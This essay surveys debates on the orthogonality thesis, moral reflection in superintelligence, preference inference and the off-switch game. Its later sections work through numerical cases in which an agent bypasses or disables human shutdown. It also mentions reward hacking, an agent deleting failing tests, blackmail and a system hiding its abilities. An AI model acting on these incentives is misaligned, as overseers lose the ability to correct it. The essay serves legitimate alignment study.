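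Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program whose only aim is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why the same system could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. To see the off switch as a threat, it must already have considered its situation beyond the game. An adult playing chess with a young child can go further, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine's reasoning would not extend that far.

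Häggström replies that a thought can be accessible to a system in the sense that the system can consider it, or in the stronger sense that the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it. But greater intelligence makes it harder to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", and the number of wins is the same either way, then the machine's intelligence would lead it to reject the thought that keeping the promise is better.

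Müller and Cannon list four ways to explain why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or be able to but never do so. It might reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They think human experience counts against all four. Häggström agrees that the system would be able to reflect, and he rules out a failure to act because an AI system's goal just is what it acts towards. He leaves open how often it would reflect. He relies on the third explanation, arguing from goal-content integrity that the system would be reluctant to revise its goals.

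Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To compare the two goals it needs a criterion, and since it has not changed its goal yet, its criterion is still paperclips. If $U$ is the number of paperclips that will ever exist, it switches only when

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch}] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the number it expects after each choice. A more intelligent system estimates both sides more accurately, but it is still counting paperclips on both sides. Since a system devoted to ecosystems would normally make fewer paperclips, it keeps its goal.

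The inequality does sometimes favour switching goals. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and demands that it adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once and becomes an environmentalist, because this will result in more paperclips.

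The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a system that intelligent couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. This is Hume's dilemma again. Häggström later admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such a system could have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which his opponents doubt.

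Bostrom notes that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Designers could try building in such a goal, which would give the agent a reason to question its other goals. They would still have to say what makes one goal worthier than another.

Müller and Cannon read the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), thinks this is a misreading. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and an agent may be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

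Häggström and Dung have the stronger arguments on the necessity claim. An agent that judges every change by its present goal seems coherent, and it could be capable enough to be dangerous. Häggström's defence of the risk argument needs little more than that, since he aims only to establish a risk. But he assumes an agent with one clear goal that it consults on every question, including whether to keep that goal. His reasoning doesn't show how likely developers are to produce such an agent.

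### Goals that an agent has to work out

Petersen doubts that a superintelligence would start with a clear goal. Even "maximise paperclips" does not specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long, if it exists in a simulated world, or if the system has already turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into paperclips. Designers could not answer every such question in advance, so a system with a goal of any complexity has to learn part of what its goal is.

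Petersen responds to Hume's dilemma by making coherence the standard. A system can compare possible versions of its goal with one another, with its beliefs and with the means available, and look for the set that fits together best. A goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips fails this test, as does one that calls for a material that doesn't exist. Coherence can therefore guide learning, but Petersen considers it too formal to count as a goal itself. He thinks people reason like this too, as Scrooge does when he comes to value good cheer over money. This change is hard to distinguish from choosing an end, even if it can also be described as finding a better means to the happiness he always wanted. As Aristotle observed, calling happiness the chief good is close to a platitude, so Scrooge still had to work out what happiness consists of.

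From there, Petersen tries to reach ethics in four steps:

1. **Future selves.** A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense with Parfit's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. She may have to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems less like one agent with an odd preference than like two agents at war.
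2. **Successors.** Software can easily be copied or split, so there is no sharp line between an AI system's future self and its descendant. A system that has to fit its plans together with the one has to do so with the other.
3. **Designers.** The same connection runs backwards to the people whose purposes the goal came from. The system can guess why they wanted paperclips, and it will aim for useful ones.
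4. **Everyone else.** The designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's. A system that tries to make all these goals cohere in order to settle its own is, Petersen suggests, more or less reasoning ethically.

The last two steps are much weaker than the first two. Two things can differ in importance even if no sharp line separates them. A system could coherently give most weight to its own successors, less to its designers and almost none to strangers. Petersen acknowledges a related objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who pointed out that a Caligula bent on maximising suffering might be thoroughly coherent. Petersen hopes that a superintelligence's beliefs about copying and personal identity would set it apart from Caligula. But a software Caligula could hold those beliefs and still want everyone to suffer, including its own copies.

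Hume's dilemma also applies to the learning scheme that Petersen takes from Bostrom. The system considers many possible utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes, and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. To learn from evidence, it needs a "value criterion" that defines "right". Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify this criterion in detail. The system may become considerate if the criterion refers to what people would want on reflection, but it will learn to serve a company's profits if the criterion refers to those. The designers have to choose the criterion, both in this scheme and in designs that keep a system uncertain about its objective.

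Petersen describes himself as playing devil's advocate, and he estimates a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical". His summary of the argument contains six claims. If they were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 82% for all six to have a 30% chance of being true. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of a given alloy, shape and size. He says a superintelligence with a goal like that would leave us in serious trouble.

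### Moral knowledge and moral motives

A more familiar version of the reflection argument starts from the idea that clever people are better at seeing what is right. In an online summary of his paper, also titled *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under a 1933 law, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose the regime. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler.

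The philosopher Peter Railton made a more careful argument in 2020, which Dung discusses. He suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common root. He based this partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, designers couldn't easily remove a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity without also damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton does not say that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his suggestion supports only the tendency claim and is compatible with orthogonality.

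Dung replies that moral understanding is not moral motivation. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about morality. This is a good reply if by "responsive" Railton means only that the system would recognise ethical features. But the word could also mean that the system would give those features weight when it acts. On that reading, Railton is claiming that the motive develops along with the ability, and Dung would have to show that systems that learn can acquire the ability without the motive. Dung mentions psychopaths as people who may understand morality perfectly well without being moved by it, but the example is disputed. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing how much general ability psychopaths lose and whether artificial systems learn in a similar way.

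Moral philosophy offers another route from knowledge to motive. Häggström sets out three claims that would together make a superintelligence moral:

- **Moral realism:** there are objective moral truths.
- **Moral cognitivism,** as he uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

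Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, his account of the paperclip maximiser fails, because a sufficiently intelligent system would give up its goal on learning that the goal was wrong. He is sceptical but does not rule it out. Even if it holds, people might not like the result. He cites Bostrom's discussion of the case where the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to rearrange matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are nowhere near that form, so it would kill us all.

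Philosophers disagree about these claims. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

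Dung's main objection is that internalism, however popular, would still allow a superintelligence to announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. He defines internalism as the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. He then imagines an amoralist, perhaps a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that his moral judgements are sincere. He may be using "ought" just to report what other people regard as obligatory. In the case of the superintelligence, internalism likewise implies only that the system did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which Dung says is not comforting.

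Many internalists hold weaker views. Some think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and others think different motives can outweigh them. These views support the thesis even less. A defender can still reply to Dung that a sufficiently intelligent system would make sincere moral judgements, not just imitate them. But on the internalist's definition, a judgement is sincere only if it motivates, so the defender is assuming that enough intelligence brings moral motivation, which the argument was supposed to establish.

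In *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a post written with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, the inventor Max Abecassis argues that a system can't keep improving itself without evaluating the criteria it uses to tell better designs from worse ones, including its goals. He expects such a system to treat an arbitrary goal as a defect and remove it. He believes it would apply objective principles, such as the fact that spheres enclose the most volume for their surface area and that hexagons divide a plane efficiently.

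The examples don't support the conclusion. A honeycomb of hexagons needs about 7% less wall than a grid of squares with cells of the same area, but this doesn't show that saving wall is worth doing. A paperclip maximiser could use the same geometry to pack paperclips. Slow code is inefficient because it hinders a system in pursuing its goal, so a goal isn't inefficient in this sense just because it is arbitrary. Abecassis says that the gap between recognising something and being moved by it disappears at a high enough level of pattern recognition, but this assumes a connection between the two that Hume denied.

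He also concedes that a superintelligence might hide its abilities from people who treat it as a threat. He regards this as a defensive response by a basically benevolent system, but if so, wisdom as he describes it would not guarantee honesty.

### People who change their ends

People appear to revise their final goals after reflection. A careerist may decide that a family matters more, or a soldier may become a pacifist. If these are real changes of final goal, Häggström's inequality can't hold for every intelligent agent. Dung accepts that someone in his position has to explain why a superintelligence would be different, and he gives two answers.

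One option is to treat human final goals as basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. People don't revise these, and a drive to make paperclips might be equally basic in a machine. But the comparison fails because people can act against such drives. Hunger strikers refuse food while still wanting it, and some have starved to death. If the drive for food is still one of their final goals, then an agent can act against a final goal, and a machine with a drive to make paperclips might decline to make them. If instead what people do shows what their final goals are, then hunger strikers have changed theirs.

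Dung's other answer is that machines may differ from people in how they get their goals. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to maximize a reward they specify. They can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Dung mentions video game agents that move in circles indefinitely because it earns points. If the reward determines the system's final goal, that goal doesn't come from the system's reasoning, so better reasoning is no particular reason to expect a better goal.

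This answer is more convincing because it concerns the way developers build real systems. Dung acknowledges that he does not know whether every reward could teach a system the full range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards can, then broad ability would limit which goals a system could have. He is also unsure whether the argument extends to systems trained in other ways. The argument also assumes that a trained system's goal is the reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned reward, so the system could end up pursuing something that merely coincided with the reward.

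Bostrom and Häggström suggest instead that people let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what their goals are. Häggström describes people as trying out aims more or less haphazardly until something resonates. The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, knows exactly what it wants, and he compares its single-mindedness to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot. If he is right, changing one's goals results from confusion about them, and a more intelligent being might do it less.

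But developers who train a system by rewarding its behaviour do not write down its final goal either, and the system may come out of training as confused as we are. Petersen's kind of reasoning could then apply. Peli Grietzer goes further and denies that rational agents have final goals at all. Häggström, drawing on comments from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers a system whose goal can change over time, and pictures the goal moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. If orthogonality holds, it could settle almost anywhere, and if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, it could settle in only one place. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, with the starting point determining which one the system reaches. Such a system would revise its goals, but its designers would still have to start it in the right region.

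### Values from evolution and from text

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values were never separate in living things. Organisms evolved to perceive and reason in ways that helped them survive. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste is both a prediction and a judgement of value. Animals notice dangers and opportunities and ignore most of the background. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

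Heylighen adds that no intelligence could work otherwise. A chess player with about 30 moves to choose from at each of about 60 turns faces some $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant before calculating, and Heylighen thinks that values do this. A paperclip maximiser with one rigid goal and no other values would never get through its options, so it could not conquer the world.

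An agent does need a filter of this kind, but the filter need not contain any ethics. AlphaZero, whose only goal is to win, plays chess far better than any human. It handles the huge number of possible games with a learned estimate of which positions lead to a win. Acting in the wider world would require much broader knowledge of what is relevant, but a system could acquire that knowledge in pursuit of a single goal. Evolution does not favour wisdom in particular either; for example, it gave predators values that help them eat.

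Heylighen does not claim that the evolutionary argument applies directly to trained systems, since language models have no body to keep alive and no drive to survive, and they take their goals from users. He thinks they acquire values by learning to continue human writing, most of which expresses values that its readers find acceptable. If the text so far is "Killing innocent people is", the likely next words condemn the killing. He argues that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation, except perhaps what it has read about Bostrom's thought experiment.

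This is a serious reason to doubt that orthogonality describes how language models turn out, and it is some of the best support for the tendency claim. The same training data makes the models knowledgeable and exposes them to human values, so their knowledge and values could well improve together. But the values would still come from the data, and an equally able model trained on different data might not have them, which counts against the necessity claim.

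The protection may also be uneven. Human writing includes many lies, swindles and excuses, and Heylighen cites no measurements of how much of it a model absorbs. His argument works much better against plans that nobody would propose than against ordinary bad behaviour. Programmers sometimes delete a test that keeps failing, and Chang's coding agent, which does the same, could easily have learned this from people.

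Developers usually go on to train language models with rewards. Heylighen accepts that strong pressure to maximise a single measure would encourage reward hacking, or scoring well in ways that defeat the measure's purpose. He also accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants developers to train in guardrails against this. He cites studies suggesting that models which reason better also reason better about moral dilemmas. But those studies concern the models' judgements, and Dung would readily grant that a superintelligence could judge well. A better test would be how models act when they can earn more reward by doing something they judge wrong when asked.

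## Whether a machine can work out what its designers meant

A system that never had the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would not need to reflect its way out of it. Nobody who asks a machine for paperclips wants it to use up the planet, and according to the understanding argument, any machine capable of doing that would know this. The argument has three steps:

1. A system can outwit people on a large scale only if it predicts them very well.
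2. A system that predicts people that well can tell what they meant by an instruction.
3. So it will do what they meant.

The first step is plausible, and language models have made the second more plausible than it was ten years ago. Most of the dispute is about the third step.

### Pinker, Mitchell and LeCun

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the purest version of the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He considers stories in which an AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to maximise happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He calls these stories self-refuting because they depend on people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands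 a simple request. Pinker argues that the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to install it. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his argument that a system obsessed with paperclips would be "artificially stupid".

Earlier in the same extract, however, Pinker says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". He uses this to dismiss the fear that clever machines will want to dominate us, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. But by the same reasoning, a machine could be smart enough to know what people want without wanting to give it to them. Both claims appear again in his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. His point about testing doesn't have this problem, but it relies on the designers' good sense, not the machine's.

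The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell avoids the inconsistency because she doubts that goals and intelligence can be separated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had imagined a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, replied that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that a machine's objectives would develop along with its other abilities as it took part in human society. In a 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she added that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence that has no goals until humans insert them.

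Mitchell says she can't prove this, and her evidence comes from a single kind of mind. Even if she is right, the conclusion is less reassuring than she suggests. If designers can't insert goals, they can't insert good ones. A machine that gets its objectives from its upbringing will be only as considerate as that upbringing makes it, and some people who grow up in human society become clever and ruthless.

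Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, is often grouped with Pinker and Mitchell, but his argument is different. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which Russell described a toy world where a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee and a human might switch it off. The robot has a button that disables the human, and the optimal robot presses it. LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way to add terms to the objective later. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compares such machines to transatlantic jets, which nobody would have filled with a thousand passengers before testing.

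None of this requires the machine to infer what anyone meant. LeCun relies on designers to foresee trouble and fix what they didn't foresee, so his optimism doesn't support the intelligence-completeness thesis. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped maximising time spent in the app. Russell took this as proof of his point, since competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's later design could lead to kind and controllable machines only if someone solves a hard problem with its "intrinsic cost" module. Any plan to correct the objective later also requires a machine that will let people change it.

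### Knowing and caring

In a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger attacked the third step. He separates knowing what the designers meant from having that as a goal, just as Dung separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A tax adviser, for example, may understand what legislators intended by a rule and use that understanding to find a loophole.

Designers could try to make "do what we mean" the system's goal. Bensinger thought the timing would be a problem. While the system is weak enough for programmers to edit, it can't yet work out what they mean. By the time it can, it may have a reason to stop them from editing it. The programmers would therefore have to direct the early system towards an understanding it doesn't yet have.

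This reply defeats the necessity claim, but language models have changed the order of events that it assumes. The dispute over what they show began with an older parable, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, a man tries to get his elderly mother out of a burning building using an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a future with a high enough score comes about. The pump has a Regret Button as a precaution, and futures in which he presses it score very low. He starts to reach for the button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it, so this future scores well.

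In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had weakened the case for worry based on such stories. GPT-4 will answer much as a sensible person would when asked whether the beam is an acceptable outcome. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had thought it very hard to produce a function that scores outcomes roughly as humans would, and that a language model now comes close to being one. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

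Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answered that Barnett had misunderstood them. They had expected a capable system to predict human judgements, but said the difficulty was making it pursue what those judgements favour. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the parable is about a pump with no mind, not an AI system, so it can't show that minds will fail to understand.

That seems right about the parable, but Barnett's practical point holds. Language models understand instructions while developers can still retrain them, which makes Bensinger's timing problem less severe. Developers can also use one model's judgements to train another. A function that agrees with people about ordinary cases may still go wrong when a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. But the argument has moved from whether a machine could know what we mean to whether training makes it act on what it knows.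 Developers try to connect knowing and acting themselves by rewarding a model for following the sense of a request.

### What behaviour shows about preferences

Even a machine whose only goal was to give people what they want would have to find out what that is. One proposal is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes what people do and infers the reward function they are pursuing. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a machine can't determine that function from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

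They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden things. A reward function $R$ describes what the person wants. A planner $p$ turns those wants into a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in every situation, and it contains all of the person's skill and all of their mistakes. The observer knows $\pi$ and has to find a pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Chang's patient with back pain shows the difficulty. He keeps taking painkillers, and at least four accounts fit:

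- He wants the pain to stop, and he is good at getting what he wants.
- He wants a healthy back, but he mistakenly treats the pain as the whole problem.
- He wants nothing in particular and takes the pills out of habit.
- He wants as much pain as possible and reliably chooses the action that gives him the least.

The last account is absurd, but it makes the same predictions. Watching him for longer would not rule it out, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation. If he would stop taking the pills once a doctor explained the damage, then stopping in that situation is part of the habit, and the perverse account can include it too.

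Two plausible explanations of the same behaviour can also assume opposite preferences. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob, who can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

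The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, the same measure that Legg and Hutter use for environments, and find that it favours the wrong accounts. Given a description of what a person does, a few more lines of code are enough to build any of these pairs:

- a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere;
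- a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the smallest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward function.

No pair of planner and reward that reproduces the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, so these pairs are all close to the minimum complexity. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible account adds very little complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

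A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to describe a person's errors in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to specify how much of each bid was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this point informally, because formally defining "sensible" would come close to solving the problem.

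People nevertheless guess one another's preferences regularly, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have got from observation alone. A machine would need some of these assumptions too, and would not get them just by being more intelligent. This weakens the second step of the understanding argument as well as the third. A very capable system could predict that most people would say the patient wants a healthy back, but it would still need an assumption to infer from this what the patient wants.

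### What language adds

Speech is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem covers it. A patient who says "I want my back to last" might always say the opposite of what he wants. But to use what he says, designers need only the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say. Human writing also contains many judgements about other people's aims and errors, so a language model that learns to predict it can apply people's normative assumptions without anyone having written them down as rules.

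This makes the theorem much less discouraging in practice. The theorem shows that inference needs a starting point, but not that one is hard to provide. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason for despair, and hope that a few assumptions and enough data will make the inference possible.

Language doesn't remove the need to choose among human judgements, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other research in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported. In Mitchell's example, we want an assistant to be truthful, but we may also want it to withhold something to protect someone's privacy or safety, and nobody can list all the exceptions in advance.

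A system that understands language can also ask what its designers meant. Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which she could type after an error to make the machine guess her intention. It worked surprisingly often, but she had to notice the error first. To check before it acts, a machine needs some reason to think it might be wrong about the goal.

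### An agent that doubts its objective

Russell wants to build that reason into the machine by having it aim at whatever people want while remaining unsure what that is. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates this with an example from Bostrom. Suppose a machine's goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The goal stays the same as the machine's beliefs about those values change. Even before it learns much about the contents, the machine has a good reason not to hurt anyone, because the envelope probably forbids it.

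Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models this problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot has to learn from what the human does, and the human has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the framework to study shutdown. A robot considers an action whose value to the human is $U$. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to bypass the human, as co-author Russell later argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (IEEE Spectrum). Doubt about the objective can reverse that incentive.

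Suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to delete a folder. It estimates a 60% chance that the folder is junk, in which case deleting it is worth +10 to the developer, and a 40% chance that it holds the only copy of something important, in which case deleting it is worth −12. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the developer never makes mistakes, she will approve the deletion only when the folder is junk, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. An agent that maximises expected value to the developer will therefore ask, and leave the off switch alone.

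Real developers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in either case, asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 12\,\varepsilon = 6 - 10.8\,\varepsilon.$$

This is more than 1.2 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.44, so the developer is worth asking even if she is wrong two times in five. But her choice has to depend on what the folder contains. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never be better than both of the other options.

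Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the incentive to wait in general as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\pi^{H}(U)\,U\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\pi^{H}(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. With a perfectly rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also study people who make more mistakes when less is at stake, assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

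The game is a counterexample to Chang's claim that the question of whether a goal merits optimisation lies outside the optimisation. One of the coding agent's three options is to ask "Should I do this at all?", and the agent chooses it because it has the highest expected value.

Chang could answer that the designers made this possible by giving the agent the goal of serving the developer and leaving it unsure what that required. The agent also has no reason to question its highest goal. If the developer wants something that harms outsiders, the agent counts their losses only as far as she cares about them. So the game supports Chang's view that designers have to provide for goal-questioning, but they can do so through the agent's initial beliefs, without a separate layer.

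### When the doubt runs out

The agent's willingness to ask depends on how unsure it is. Let $p$ be its probability that the folder is junk. Asking is better than acting at once while

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{12\,(1-\varepsilon)}{10\,\varepsilon}.$$

If the developer errs 5% of the time, the agent stops asking once $p$ passes about 0.96. Each independent clue that is twice as likely if the folder is junk as if it isn't doubles the odds, so four such clues raise $p$ from 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1) to 0.96 (24 to 1).

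| Developer's error rate | Agent stops asking above | Clues needed, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 2 |
| 5% | 96% | 4 |
| 1% | 99.2% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 99.92% | 10 |

Making the developer fifty times as reliable, from 5% errors to 0.1%, buys only six more clues' worth of deference.

It isn't necessarily bad for an agent to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. If the agent's probabilities are right, the developer is better off when an agent that is more than 96% sure doesn't ask. But the probabilities may be wrong. An agent that starts out 99% sure that every unfamiliar folder is junk is the kind that most needs an off switch, yet it will not ask a developer who errs 5% of the time.

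Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty about what its designers want matches the evidence. Extra doubt makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible.

Ryan Carey developed the objection about wrong beliefs in a 2018 paper, "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). He constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the agent's model of the reward removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious weakness because people want an off switch partly to protect against programming errors. Carey suggested looking for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, checked module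 works properly, instead of relying on all of the agent's initial beliefs.

Another objection, "the problem of fully updated deference", comes from an essay on the website Arbital. Doubt gives an agent a reason to collect information, but letting people switch it off is only one way to collect it. The agent might learn more by observing people, questioning them or modelling their brains. Once it had learned all it could, it would act on its best estimate, and any remaining doubt would give it no reason to accept shutdown.

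Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly concede that the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their game, and that if there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Suppose the agent in the folder example could disable the switch and find out for certain what the folder contains, but doing so reduced its payoff by 0.3. That option would be worth 5.7, while asking a developer who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.46. The agent would bypass her whenever its own investigation reduced the payoff by less than 0.54.

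Human error can also give an agent a reason to interfere with people. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, if only to make them pursue those preferences perfectly. They note that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Most people value making their own decisions, so an agent would have less reason to take over if its designers made sure it gave this proper weight. Petersen adds that an agent learning its goal has some incentive towards "thinkful wishing", or deciding that people want something easy to provide.

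Defenders of the approach have some good replies. An agent that knew a person's preferences perfectly could still have a reason to defer, because the person may know facts about the world that it doesn't. Designers can also give the agent broad initial beliefs, so that it never becomes certain of a wrong goal. This helps less than it might seem to, because the agent in the example stops asking once it is 96% sure. But the agent would defer for longer if a mistake could be catastrophic. If deleting the wrong folder caused a loss of 1,200 instead of 12, it would keep asking a developer who errs 5% of the time until it was 99.96% sure. In the exchange with LeCun, Russell also suggested that machines should be "minimally invasive", leaving alone any part of the world whose value is unclear. Each of these replies still depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which are of little use, however broad,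 if they leave out the loss that matters.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the earlier assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. It finds that, when each side has private information, even an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose the coding agent has seen a backup that the developer doesn't know about, and has no way to tell her. If asked, she would sensibly stop the deletion, so the agent serves her better by not asking. This is a difficulty for the uncertainty approach, because more capable systems will often know things that their users don't.

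Aran Nayebi's "Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents" (2025) responds by giving an agent several separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans and keeping the off switch available ranked above the task. The agent's deference doesn't depend on doubt, so it has a reason to accept shutdown even when it is sure that the human is wrong. But its designers have to specify deference correctly themselves rather than leave the agent to work it out from what people want.

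## Governing objectives with a separate layer

Nayebi's agent accepts shutdown because its designers ranked deference above the task, not because it worked out that it should. Chang takes the same approach to wisdom in general, which he says must be "installed, not deduced". He contrasts his wisdom layer, which reshapes an objective before the system optimises it, with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want without assessing whether optimising it would be wise.

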